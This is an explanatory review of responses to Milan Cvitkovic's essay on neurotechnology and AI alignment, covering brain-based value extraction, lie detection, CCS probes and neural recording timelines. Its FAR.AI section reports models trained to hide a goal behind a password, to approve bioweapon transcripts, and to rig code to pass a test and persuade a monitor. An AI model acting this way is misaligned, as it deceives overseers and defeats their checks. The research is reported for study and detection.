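# How readers responded to Milan Cvitkovic's essay "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment"

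## What the essay argues and how much discussion it drew

In his 2023 essay "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment", Milan Cvitkovic argues that making artificial intelligence act in keeping with human values requires better tools for measuring and changing the brain. He published the essay on his website and linked to it on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in the risks of advanced AI, where he asked readers for feedback.

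Cvitkovic is a co-founder of Integral Neurotechnologies, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Milan Cvitkovic*. The year before the essay, he wrote a much longer report on neurotechnology, *Cause Area: Differential Neurotechnology Development* (2022), for the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

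The few people who responded to the essay argued about what people need to know about the brain to align AI. Readers of the 2022 report, rather than the essay, questioned whether the devices would work.

### Four terms

In the 2022 report, Cvitkovic defines neurotechnology as any tool that "directly, exogenously observes or manipulates the state of biological nervous systems". The EA Forum's topic page uses nearly the same wording. What counts depends mostly on the word "exogenously", which means from outside. Antidepressants, MRI scanners, electrode implants and beams of ultrasound aimed at the brain all count. Exercise and virtual-reality glasses do not, because they affect the brain through the body's own pathways. Meditation and hypnosis are borderline, and Cvitkovic leaves them aside. Several of the proposals below need only a good enough scanner, although the word "neurotechnology"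 tends to suggest implants.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a kind of neurotechnology that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or both. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes a 2016 demonstration at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, in which a paralyzed monkey took steps because a system turned activity in its cortex into commands for the nerves of its leg. That essay credits the result to machine learning software that decoded the brain's activity in real time, and does not credit the electrodes. AI helped neurotechnology in that case, and Cvitkovic argues that neurotechnology can also help AI.

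*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* roughly defines AI alignment as the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. It reports on a meeting where 16 researchers and specialists tried to map what neurotechnology could do for alignment. The most ambitious idea in this area is whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would.

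### The step in the argument that the replies reveal

Copies of the LessWrong thread include the discussion but not the essay's text, and the replies explain only one step of its reasoning. Joseph Emerson describes that step in a comment and calls it "Proposition 1 Reason 2", which shows that Cvitkovic organized the essay into numbered propositions with numbered reasons under them.

In Emerson's paraphrase of the reasoning, a researcher who wants to know whether an AI model performs some operation familiar from human thought must first define that operation, and the best way to validate the definition is to test it in humans.

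Lying is a useful example, which Emerson discusses at some length. In the ordinary sense, a lie is at least a claim that contradicts what the speaker believes, perhaps one intended to make someone else believe something false. To look for such lies inside a language model, a researcher needs a mechanistic definition that specifies which internal states, in which relation to each other, amount to lying. That definition could easily be wrong, and it is hard to test on the model because nobody has an independent record of when the model is lying. With people, an experimenter can instruct a volunteer to lie and compare the brain activity with that of a volunteer who is honestly mistaken. This is presumably where neurotechnology would help, since checking a mechanism against human brains requires recordings detailed enough to show it.

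This step depends on the assumption introduced by its opening "suppose". It is relevant to alignment to the extent that alignment depends on knowing whether models carry out recognizably human operations. Emerson is sympathetic to the reasoning but doubts that alignment depends on this. On its own, the step would also show only that brain recording is the best available check on one kind of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), which is a narrower claim than the title's claim that neurotechnology is critical for alignment as a whole.

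### The mechanisms in the 2022 report

The 2022 report has a fuller list of ways brain tools might make AI safer, but the LessWrong replies don't show how much of it Cvitkovic carried over into the essay.

The report is about differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others. Cvitkovic wrote it with research help from AJ Kourabi, Sabrina Singh and Neiman Mathew, and a shorter version was entered in a prize competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cvitkovic lists safe AI as one of several potential benefits, along with treating brain disorders and reducing suffering. Despite the word "critical" in the title, Cvitkovic only calls the work worth considering as part of a portfolio of AI safety efforts, partly because it employs neurobiologists and medical device engineers and so mostly doesn't compete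 with other safety research for people. In discussing impacts, Cvitkovic openly makes the large assumption that sufficiently advanced technology could control neural activity to any degree physics allows. Cvitkovic separately estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years of concerted effort before the tools meaningfully help AI safety.

Many alignment proposals depend on people telling an AI system what they approve of, through language or another deliberate act such as voting. Cvitkovic suggests that brain imaging could detect moral intuitions, uncertainty and judgments without people having to express them. A person might wear a brain sensor through the day, along with smart glasses that record the situation that prompted each reaction. This would provide more data about people's values, and the data might also be better if imaging could separate moral judgments from the motivated reasoning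 and reworked memories that get mixed into what people say.

Cvitkovic doesn't address a difficulty with training the decoder. Training requires a record of the person's actual moral judgments, and the obvious record is the person's own account, which is the signal the scanner is supposed to improve on. A decoder trained this way could still save effort by collecting judgments passively, but showing that its output was truer than the person's words would require some further standard. The report does propose a milestone for forecasters, the date when an imaging system can predict a user's moral judgments, on a two-way choice, with more than 90% accuracy. That milestone would test the claim about quantity much better than the claim about quality.

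The same part of the report covers wellbeing, which people are bad at remembering and predicting. In Cvitkovic's example, global disease-burden data imply that people rate moderate depression as about two to four times worse than living with a limp, but people who have had both depression and mobility problems rate it ten times worse. If a scanner could measure wellbeing accurately, the measurement could become part of what an AI system tries to maximize. Cvitkovic warns about wireheading (directly manipulating the brain's pleasure or motivation systems) and Goodharting (optimizing a measure until it stops tracking what it stood for), both of which an AI would have a reason to do if its target were a wellbeing reading.

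**AI modeled on the brain.** Cvitkovic writes that the human brain may be the closest thing we have to an optimizer aligned with human values, so copying parts of how it works might help. A perfect copy would be a whole brain emulation, which Cvitkovic says is aligned with at least one human's values "by definition". That doesn't guarantee that anyone else would like those values.

Short of that limit, the report describes several looser possibilities. An AI whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's might be better aligned, an idea for which Cvitkovic cites Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. Engineers might also be able to divide human cognition into parts and build only the safer ones. For example, if separate circuits handle exploration and self-preservation, engineers could copy only the exploration circuits. Another possibility is a hybrid in which living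 brain tissue keeps control of goal-setting while a machine does the rest. Cvitkovic notes the usual assumption that hybrids would lose out to pure AI systems in the long run, and values them mainly for the early stages of AI development.

These are conjectures, and the report presents them as such. Its funding request is modest, at tens of thousands of dollars for a workshop to plan experiments that would test some of Byrnes's hypotheses.

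An AI built to work like a brain might be easier to check. Researchers could put the same hard moral question to the AI and a human volunteer, then directly compare the AI's internal computations with detailed imaging of the volunteer's brain. Cvitkovic points out that this requires "human interpretability" as well as the AI kind, because a recording of someone's brain activity is of little use unless researchers can tell how that activity produced the moral judgment.

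This proposal is the closest to the step that Emerson describes from the essay, but the two use the brain differently. In the report, the brain supplies the reference answer to a particular question, and the comparison works best if the AI was designed to resemble a brain. In the essay, a researcher uses the brain to test a definition, which can then be applied to a model of any design. Both require someone to understand the human side first.

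Cvitkovic allows that values might be a property of many minds together rather than of a single brain, and might even contradict what some individuals want. He proposes using brain data to train a separate model of each of many people, which would reproduce that person's value judgments and little else. He describes this as partial whole brain emulation. An advanced AI could then consult enough of these models as a "moral parliament", on the presumption that real people would be too slow.

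Cvitkovic calls it "conceivable" that the models' error would be significantly smaller than the variance in judgments between people. This is a sensible condition. Suppose people's numerical ratings of some action have variance σ². A model that gave the average rating for everyone would have an expected squared error of exactly σ². A model must therefore have a lower error than σ² before it begins to represent a particular person. One that does no better may have learned nothing about that person, and a parliament filled with such models could be many copies of the same average voter.

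**Lie detection.** The last mechanism concerns the people who build AI. Even if somebody works out how to make AI safe, a single defector could still build an unsafe system. Cvitkovic imagines highly accurate lie detection being used by the companies that control the hardware needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Those companies could refuse to sell to anyone who hadn't passed a brain-based test of their commitment not to build certain risky systems. Cvitkovic also mentions stricter options, which use devices that monitor or modify behavior. He concedes that these may sound draconian but maintains that they don't require coercion.

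Even a perfect lie detector would show only that a buyer meant the promise on the day of the test. The buyer could later change their mind or leave the company, and the chips would still be there. The scheme would therefore need repeated testing or the monitoring that Cvitkovic treats as a further step.

The same report lists ways in which neurotechnology could make AI more dangerous. Cvitkovic concludes that blanket judgments about the balance of risk and benefit are of little use because the tools vary so much. He recommends studying specific technologies and comparing them with other safety strategies. Almost no neurotechnologists were working on AI safety when he wrote.

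### Who responded, and where

The LessWrong thread on the essay is very short. Cvitkovic wrote there, "My site doesn't have a comments section, but curious for feedback". The surviving copies contain two substantial comments and a one-word reply, "Agree!". Emerson ended one of the comments by asking Cvitkovic whether alignment without human-derived concepts was plausible, and no answer appears in the copies. The other comment is from a reader who, around 2010, used to stress the importance of neuroscience for AI values. This reader is interested in Cvitkovic's view and argues that the approach needs theories of the brain as well as tools and data.

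There is little sign of discussion elsewhere. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for more technical work, has a *Brain-Computer Interfaces* tag page that lists the write-up of the January 2023 workshop but not the essay. That is weak evidence, because many relevant posts never get the right tag. No thread about the essay has been found on the EA Forum either.

The 2022 report drew more discussion. Cvitkovic thanked 26 people, including Byrnes, for comments and suggestions. After publication, three readers wrote substantive comments on the EA Forum, and Cvitkovic replied to all three. The skeptical comments came from the two readers with practical experience in the field.

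The report was also used outside the forums, in *Differential Neurotechnology Development* (Wen, 2024), a guide for engineers thinking of entering the field. Wen says the guide's content comes largely from research by Cvitkovic and by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. She repeats the moral parliament, the brain-inspired algorithms and the human-AI hybrids, but not the lie detection scheme. She warns that the recommendations are less certain than those in her organization's other articles. Her reading list includes the 2022 report and Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI safety, but the guide never mentions the 2023 essay, which was already out.

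## Whether alignment needs knowledge taken from human brains

The two readers who left substantial comments on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* disagree. One wants brain research to supply the values that AI acts on, and regrets that so few people have tried. The other, Emerson, asks whether researchers need human concepts if they only want to stop AI systems from behaving badly. Much of the disagreement is about how much "alignment" should include.

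### Finding out what people value

The reader who wants more brain research starts from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want under better conditions, which he describes in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has respected Fred's decision without giving him what he wants.

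In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that Fred simply hates Steve and is rationalizing. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred in him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants. Nobody would reach that conclusion from Fred's own explanation, so measuring his brain could matter here. Yudkowsky allows that the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain state, or only an approximate model of their mind.

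The AI then has to combine many people's wishes, and Yudkowsky doesn't want it to do this by counting votes. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Where the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. One critic on LessWrong has objected that the extrapolation may be unpredictable nearly everywhere, since a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect which arguments they come to trust. A better scanner wouldn't fix that, because even a perfect record of Fred's brain today doesn't include what he will hear tomorrow or his mood when he hears it.

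Around 2010, the commenter used to describe CEV as basically applied neuroscience, and predicted that a research community would have a tentative, brain-based draft of human-friendly values before AGI was close. The commenter now calls this a path not taken. An older LessWrong post, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, quotes a very similar prediction, so the same person may have written both. In the post's more detailed version, neuroscientists would find out how people actually make choices, decision theorists would idealize that procedure by correcting it in ways people would themselves endorse, and engineers would build an AI that uses the result. The post compares this to making an AI that is friendly to the worm *C. elegans*, which would start with studying how the worm makes decisions. The author sees no fundamental reason to treat humans differently.

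The commenter contrasts this with two ways of delegating the job. Researchers could upload a group of wise people, run them at high speed and let them figure out what AI should value. Or they could trust a superintelligent modeler, an early AI that works out the causal structure of the human mind through very general powers of prediction. The commenter puts two alignment proposals, PreDCA and QACI, in the second category and likens the modeling involved to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. Both routes are appealing because the method is simple enough to specify once and then leave alone. The commenter instead wanted people to stay involved in extracting human values by doing ordinary research, just as people judge a model's answers throughout training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

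The older post parodies the uploading plan as a line of computer code, in which one function makes a causal model of a researcher and another has the model solve the problem of friendly AI. Nobody knows how to write either function. The author also expects that anyone with the hardware and knowledge to emulate a brain would already have nonhuman AI. A reader replied that the plan might not need neuroscience. A purely mathematical AI could look for the program most likely to have produced a long string of data that a person generated. That program would work much like an upload if someone could separate the person from the rest of the world. The reader would have preferred the direct approach but saw no viable way to start on it.

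That is still the approach's main weakness. In 2023 the commenter could point to only two pieces of it. Byrnes's methods for aligning brain-like AI might apply to the real brain if researchers knew its architecture in enough detail. June Ku has a method for deriving an idealized utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes) from the conflicting imperatives in an actual brain.

This is why the commenter advised Cvitkovic that tools and data won't be enough without theories. *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, an early LessWrong post that also favors having human scientists do this work rather than leaving it to an AI, helps show what kind of theory is missing. Decision theorists often describe an agent as maximizing expected utility, with a utility function that specifies its goals. According to the post, people aren't agents of that kind, but some part of how they make decisions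 must play the same role as a utility function. The post treats finding out what sort of decision-makers people are as a conceptual problem as well as an empirical one. Someone with a recording of every neuron would still have to decide which activity counts as a value.

This is a fair criticism of the essay's title, but Cvitkovic had already written in the 2022 report that brain recordings are of little use without "human interpretability". An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, supports both sides. It says that we poorly understand how people balance competing rewards and simulate other minds in order to cooperate, among other abilities, and it calls for studying them through large-scale neuroscience, which new neurotechnology has made more feasible. The one-word reply "Agree!" appears to answer this commenter, although its author's name wasn't preserved.

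### Whether values can wait

CEV is about the most demanding target anyone has proposed for alignment. In a discussion preserved in *All of Mitchell_Porter's Comments + Replies*, Porter assumed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's paper, still grounded its work in how the human brain makes decisions. Rob Bensinger, replying for MIRI, distinguished CEV from what he called "strawberry alignment", the ability to use an AGI safely for one limited task, such as putting two strawberries that are identical down to the cells on a plate. He considered strawberry alignment vastly easier than CEV.

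Bensinger's plan was to use limited alignment to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI, and then take as long as necessary to work out human values. Porter objected that this meant designing an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone, and asked how it would stop everyone else from building unsafe AGI in the meantime. Bensinger agreed that this question was central. But if his plan could work, a brain-based account of human values wouldn't have to be ready before the first AGI. The operators would still need to know that the system wasn't deceiving them, which is the narrower problem that Emerson's comment addresses.

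### Stopping bad behavior without human concepts

Emerson imagines a language model that gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly in other contexts. The model might be lying in the human sense, by contradicting something it believes. Or the context might have led it to play a persona that tends to give false answers, which wouldn't require the model to have any beliefs or intentions. The user gets a false answer in both cases, but researchers who defined lying in the human sense and tested their account of its mechanism on human brains would be able to detect only the first.

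Emerson would instead begin with another paper's definition of deception, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition refers only to the beliefs of the person being misled, so both the lie and the persona would count as deception, whether or not the persona has any counterpart in human thought. Researchers could then look for the operations inside the model that lead to this behavior and change them. Emerson would still study the model's internals, perhaps through something like a cognitive science of AI, and would drop only the comparison with people.

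Emerson wasn't sure how convincing this argument was. Cvitkovic may have answered it, since the stored copies of the thread are incomplete.

The behavioral definition works poorly for deception that nobody has observed. Suppose a model answers honestly whenever its developers can check, and deceives them only when it predicts that it won't be caught. The developers would have either no examples to study or only the careless and persona-driven falsehoods they happened to catch. The operations that produce those falsehoods might play no part in strategic deception. The definition also requires someone to know that the induced belief is false, which becomes harder as models answer questions that people can't check.

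Human experiments could fill part of this gap, because volunteers can deceive strategically on request. But this helps only if the model deceives in roughly the way people do, and Emerson's persona example suggests that it may not always do so. Emerson seems right that a brain-tested definition is too narrow to use alone, but it might still be a useful source of examples.

### Testing a lie detector for models on people

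Another LessWrong post argues for repeating in people an experiment on "discovering latent knowledge" that Collin Burns and colleagues ran on language models in 2022. Its author thanks Cvitkovic for helping to develop the project and credits him with many of the ideas.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "cats are mammals" marked once as true and once as false. A simple classifier, or probe, reads the model's internal activity for each version and assigns it a probability of being correct, p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody tells the probe which version is right. Training only makes this quantity as small as possible:

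(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues found that these probes identified true statements more accurately than the model's direct answers did, and stayed accurate when the model's output was false.

But a probe can satisfy the formula without finding anything like a belief. Other researchers ran a test in which some questions contained the word "banana". Suppose a probe gives 1 to the version marked true and 0 to the version marked false when "banana" is present, and reverses the two numbers when it is absent. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the score is perfect, even though the probe has only learned to detect a word. The researchers reported that CCS produced a probe like this.

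In people, an experimenter can check beliefs independently by asking a trustworthy volunteer what they believe. The proposal is to apply CCS to brain activity recorded with ultra-high-field functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and see whether it finds a feature that matches the volunteer's beliefs. The volunteers could then lie deliberately. If the feature faded when they lied, or if they could hide it by thinking about something else, there would be reason to worry that the same could happen in advanced AI.

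The author's biggest reservation is that CCS works through language. Some patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres can act on knowledge they can't put into words, and a probe trained on sentences might miss beliefs like these.

The author also considers an objection close to Emerson's, that developers could ignore what an AI believes and require it to say only verifiably true things. One reply is that people may be unable to verify what very capable systems tell them. Another is that a speaker can mislead with carefully chosen true statements. The second reply doesn't count against Emerson's position, because a definition based on inducing false beliefs already covers true statements that mislead.

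The post is a plan and reports no data. If the method failed, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the brain doesn't encode truth in a simple way or the scanner is too coarse. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons, whereas researchers can read every activation in a language model. A positive result would show that CCS can find beliefs in a system that certainly has them, which would be useful but wouldn't establish what CCS finds in a language model. The author accepts that advanced AI may well think differently from people, and says researchers should then be very careful about applying words like "deception" to it.

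### Detecting deception from a model's internals

Researchers have studied AI models without brain data. In March 2026, the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, made the case for detecting deception from a model's internal activity in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The usual alternative is black-box monitoring, in which a trusted AI system checks another's outputs for signs of deceit.

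The team trained several models to misbehave in known ways, to show what such a monitor can miss. One used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and convincingly denied having this goal unless the questioner gave a password. Another, a safety monitor, judged nearly everything accurately but approved transcripts in which the same model had helped with bioweapons. A third wrote code rigged to pass the one test it had seen, then talked a weaker monitor into accepting it, even though the researchers had warned the monitor about that trick.

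Models like these also partly solve the problem of unobserved deception. Researchers trained them to deceive, so they know when the models are being deceptive and don't need to scan the brains of people who are lying. Researchers don't yet know whether deception that a model develops by itself looks the same internally.

According to the FAR.AI team, even simple linear probes have performed well so far. The team expects strategic deception to leave a trace, because a model that deceives only when it is unlikely to be caught probably has to keep track of the truth. The team had also tested whether models would learn to evade probes during a common kind of reinforcement learning, and found surprisingly little evasion.

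The team is arguing for its own line of research, but it acknowledges the gaps. A probe may detect the wrong feature, as in the "banana" case, and few people have studied whether probes trained on one kind of data work on another. The team does not think the methods are ready to help train aligned models, as opposed to monitoring them.

On balance this work supports Emerson's position, since the researchers made this progress without comparing models with brains. They kept the human concept of a lie and wrote about what a model "knows", leaving out only the brain-based test of the definition. That test would become more valuable if probes kept failing on unfamiliar kinds of deception, but it would add little if training on more varied models and tasks fixed those failures.

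### Whether a solution must also fit the brain

In a later LessWrong post on neuroscience and alignment, the author argued that the brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers who want to give AI those values can study it scientifically and turn value alignment into a technical problem with little philosophy left to do. The author hoped that the brain contains fairly clean values, or mechanisms that generate them, which researchers could understand without understanding the rest of the brain. The author was pessimistic about every other approach too if human morality instead depends on the entire brain, because a model trained with RLHF would then lack some of the necessary computation.

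One commenter, who worked on similar problems in machine learning, thought that this conflated two ideas. Values might be visible to anyone who examines the brain closely enough, or they might be separable from the rest only after someone has worked out what to look for, which leaves the difficult conceptual question unanswered. The commenter expected neuroscience to offer useful insights but denied that a good solution has to work for brains as well as for AI. The commenter thought researchers could find value-like structures inside a model and steer them using people's stated preferences. Requiring the same theory to cover the brain would make the problem harder than necessary, and there might not be time to solve the harder version.

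The author replied that this kind of steering works only if some setting of the controls corresponds to human values. That may be true if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the AI might have nothing close to human values to adjust, and developers would have to change how they train it. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge has to come from neuroscience.

Another commenter compared human moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole, arguing that upbringing, social pressure and even brain size shape people's values, so the same algorithms in a brain hundreds of times larger might produce different ones. Cvitkovic doubted that such a mind would easily lose its reluctance to kill friends and family, and thought that finding out which conditions matter was a technical problem, though potentially a hard one. This position is more modest than the original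 post's, because it means that copying the part of the brain that handles values would not be enough. Researchers would also need to know what keeps those values in place.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

On the EA Forum, someone asked whether brain-computer interfaces or brain organoids (brain tissue grown in a lab) could help AI understand human values by connecting it to human brains. One reader replied that the difficulty in alignment is being able to aim an AI's thinking at anything in particular, not getting it to understand human values.

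Yudkowsky's paper on CEV supports that objection, even though its subject is what AI should value. He considers choosing something good for the AI to do moderately difficult in theory, and says the hard part is designing a goal that doesn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity. In one of his examples, developers train an AI to make people smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such an AI would have no reason to stop even if it had access to every human brain and understood that nobody wants this.

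The objection is strongest against plans that treat brain data as a better description of human values, including the moral decoding in Cvitkovic's 2022 report and the draft the commenter hoped for. It is weaker against the step in the essay that Emerson questioned, because developers who could tell when a model was lying would be more likely to notice that they had aimed it badly. It also leaves a reason to study how the brain produces its motives, since people generally grow up caring about others, and explaining how that happens would partly explain how to aim a mind.

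## Whether neurotechnology could be ready in time

The critics in this section doubted that useful brain tools would arrive before the AI those tools are supposed to help align. They were responding to Cvitkovic's 2022 report and to the write-up of the January 2023 workshop, which he read in draft. Neither of the substantial comments on the 2023 essay itself is about timing.

### Cvitkovic's estimates

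*Cause Area* estimates that technologies in clinical trials in 2022 might have large-scale effects in 10 to 50 years, with a mean of 30. It also gives Cvitkovic's estimate of 10 to 20 years for AI safety, which assumes concerted effort on technologies in trials or at an earlier stage. If that effort had begun in 2022, the benefits would have come between 2032 and 2042.

The 30-year figure comes from the histories of earlier technologies. Surgeons first implanted prototype deep brain stimulators in the late 1960s, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted sales until someone supplied trial data, and the devices took about 40 years to come into regular use. Cochlear implants took about 50 years from the first experiments in 1957. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull, went from a human demonstration in 1985 to approval for depression in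 2008. Prozac took only 15 years from synthesis to approval, and patients adopted it almost immediately. Cvitkovic also looked at mobile phones, laser eye surgery and breast implants.

He admits that these histories don't define adoption consistently. They also start from different events, such as the first synthesis of a drug or the first operation on a person. A bigger problem is that most of them describe successes, and the average excludes devices that never reach patients. Thirty years may therefore be optimistic for a typical device, although Cvitkovic allows for 20 years in either direction.

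The 10-to-20-year estimate covers only the time from laboratory development to a successful demonstration in humans. Cvitkovic thinks getting that far is enough for AI safety because a scanner might be useful with very few users. For example, if developers trained an AI to imitate one person's values, better access to that person's moral judgments could make a large difference.

### Practitioners' doubts

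A former BCI researcher commented on the EA Forum that the essay reminded them of a thesis they had written with the same enthusiasm about 15 years earlier. They had since moved to investment work because the field seemed stuck. They had hoped to read about a breakthrough, but said people were already using or discussing most of the listed BCI technologies when they worked in the field. They wrote that progress was "nowhere close to AI timelines".

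The commenter blamed two physical barriers. The tissue and bone around the brain act as a low-pass filter, so sensors outside the head pick up slow, broad signals but miss the fast detail. Electrodes inside the skull avoid this, but the brain forms scar tissue around an implant. The implant then needs a stronger signal to get through the scar, which causes more scarring. Immunosuppressant drugs can prevent this, but the commenter didn't expect anyone to take them, or have skull surgery, for a recreational device.

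Cvitkovic replied that three newer methods get around these barriers, and that none of them existed 15 years earlier. They were minimally invasive ultrasound, cells engineered to respond to light, and endovascular BCIs, whose electrodes a surgeon threads into the brain through a blood vessel. He admitted that he had done a bad job of highlighting recent successes. He also agreed that people would be slow to adopt non-medical BCIs, but said AI safety didn't require fast adoption.

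The last point is a good answer to this commenter, who had limited the criticism to non-medical uses. A few well-informed volunteers might accept a risk that consumers wouldn't. But some proposals would require many participants, such as collecting moral judgments from people as they go about their day or consulting models of a large and varied group. The endovascular method also gives up a lot of detail to avoid opening the skull, since the best-known device has only about 16 recording channels.

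A second practitioner doubted that existing methods mattered for civilizational or existential risks, however useful they were in medicine. Given the results so far, this person would not fund electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, or functional MRI to reduce those risks. Stimulating healthy people's brains seemed to improve their thinking less than education, exercise or sleep. The commenter expected computational work to have more impact than devices that probe the brain directly.

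Cvitkovic largely agreed about existing methods and said that his recommendations left them out. He argued for tools that would vastly outperform them, and said that computational neuroscience would itself depend on better measurements. This makes his position more consistent, but it also makes his AI safety argument for neurotechnology depend on devices that had yet to be developed.

A third reader was more enthusiastic and thought the greatest benefit would be gains in wisdom and intelligence, which might help people get past the coming existential risks. The reader thought BCIs would be a huge deal if feasible in the next 10 to 40 years and asked for forecasts. Cvitkovic wanted more research on this, especially on how to define wisdom in a measurable way.

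A delay would be especially harmful for this use, because people would need time to use the enhancement after getting it. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, a March 2023 reply to a different LessWrong post, wrote that enhancement could help with alignment if it were available at scale before AGI, but that we probably wouldn't get much out of it by then. He added that it wouldn't let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, so it would have to help them make better decisions early on, such as how to align the first AGI. Another commenter on the same post gave "essentially zero" credence to upgrading humans within about 15 years.

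### The workshop's rankings

The workshop lasted two hours, and its 16 participants sorted their ideas into six clusters:

- using BCIs to extract human knowledge and values
- enhancing people, including alignment researchers
- studying how people form values
- cyborgism, which combines human and AI thinking
- whole brain emulation
- using brain signals as a reward when training AI

The participants then split into groups, and each group ranked the clusters on one measure. The approaches with the most potential impact on alignment also looked the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since participants expected it to be slow and difficult but not to have a correspondingly large impact. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* concludes that hardware might not be ready before AGI, and calls this a major risk for all the approaches.

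These rankings are weak evidence. They order only six broad categories, and the organizers quickly ranked cost themselves because nobody chose to join that group. Participants ranked development times on the assumption that neuroscience would progress very well, and feasibility on the assumption that good enough devices already existed. Ranking development times from fastest to slowest also doesn't show whether even the fastest approach would be ready before AGI.

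The write-up suggests better forecasts, slower AGI development and healthcare investment as ways to deal with the timing problem, but says that slowing AGI would require cooperation against strong financial incentives. Healthcare investors have money, but their goals may differ from those of alignment researchers.

One commenter suggested using devices that people already own, such as a smartwatch that measures skin response or a simple EEG headset. These might pick up a coarse signal of fear or disgust at an AI's behavior. Without waiting for new hardware, researchers could test whether this signal was more trustworthy than feedback from another AI system. However, they could probably learn very little from it about why someone was disgusted.

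### How long it would take to record a whole brain

Another commenter thought that most of the interesting applications needed very many precise connections, perhaps millions, which would be hard to make safely with "big clumsy electrodes". Sumner Norman, a BCI developer who helped write up the workshop, agreed and tried to estimate how slowly electrodes were improving.

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reported that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years for several decades. Norman applied this trend, starting from 10,000 neurons in 2023, which he called optimistic. He took a mouse brain to have about 10⁸ neurons and a human brain about 10¹¹, and concluded that researchers could record every neuron in a mouse by 2030 and in a human by 2104.

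Those inputs give much later dates. The time required is:

years = 7.4 × log₂(neurons in the brain ÷ neurons recorded now)

Going from 10⁴ neurons to the mouse's 10⁸ is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes 13.3 doublings, or 98 years. Going from 10⁴ to the human's 10¹¹ is a 10-million-fold increase, which takes 23.3 doublings, or 172 years. The dates should therefore be about 2121 and 2195. Norman's dates are 74 years apart, which is correct because the human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse brain. His mistake is in the first step, because the seven years from 2023 to 2030 allow only about one doubling, to roughly 20,000 neurons.

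The trend has held up fairly well. Stevenson and Kording predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) finds that recordings of hundreds to thousands are now routine. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* puts the doubling time for electrode recordings at about seven years, while xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives Stevenson's updated estimate as six. A six-year doubling time would bring the dates forward to about 2103 for the mouse and 2163 for the human.

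Microscopes have improved faster than electrodes. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 researchers had imaged a million neurons at once in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings* (Stringer and Pachitariu) puts the largest microscope recordings in the hundreds of thousands of neurons. If the number started at one million in 2021 and still doubled only every 7.4 years, it would reach the whole mouse brain earlier, around 2070. Urai and colleagues speculate that this could take as little as two decades or more than a century.

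Recording neurons with a microscope doesn't help much with people. Light scatters in brain tissue, which limits how deep a microscope can image, and researchers often have to thin the skull or put a window in it. Most of these recordings also track calcium, which changes too slowly to show exactly when a neuron fires.

Electrodes also destroy neurons, a problem that faster doubling wouldn't solve. The butcher number, a measure that Norman credits to Markus Meister, is the number of neurons a device destroys for each neuron it records. It is about 200 for a Utah array, a small bed of rigid needles used in many human BCI studies, and about 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe, a much thinner device used mainly in animals. Recording 10,000 neurons with Utah arrays would destroy about 2 million, a tiny part of a human brain. But even at a constant ratio of 2.5, probes could record at most 29% of the brain's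 neurons, because by then they would have destroyed the other 71%. Norman says whole brain emulation needs a butcher number of zero, and doesn't think electrodes can reach it while still recording single neurons.

Most of Cvitkovic's proposals don't require recording anywhere near every neuron. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment in which a decoder using only the strongest shared pattern of activity in part of the visual cortex predicted choices almost as well as one using all the data. They think recording more neurons may add only limited insight for some questions. A moral judgment is probably harder to decode than a choice in a controlled visual task, and nobody knows how many neurons it would take. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against emulation by electrodes, but much weaker evidence against a lie detector or a wellbeing scanner. The commenter who wanted millions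 of connections was thinking of enhancement, which would also require writing to the brain on a massive scale.

### Implants and ultrasound in late 2026

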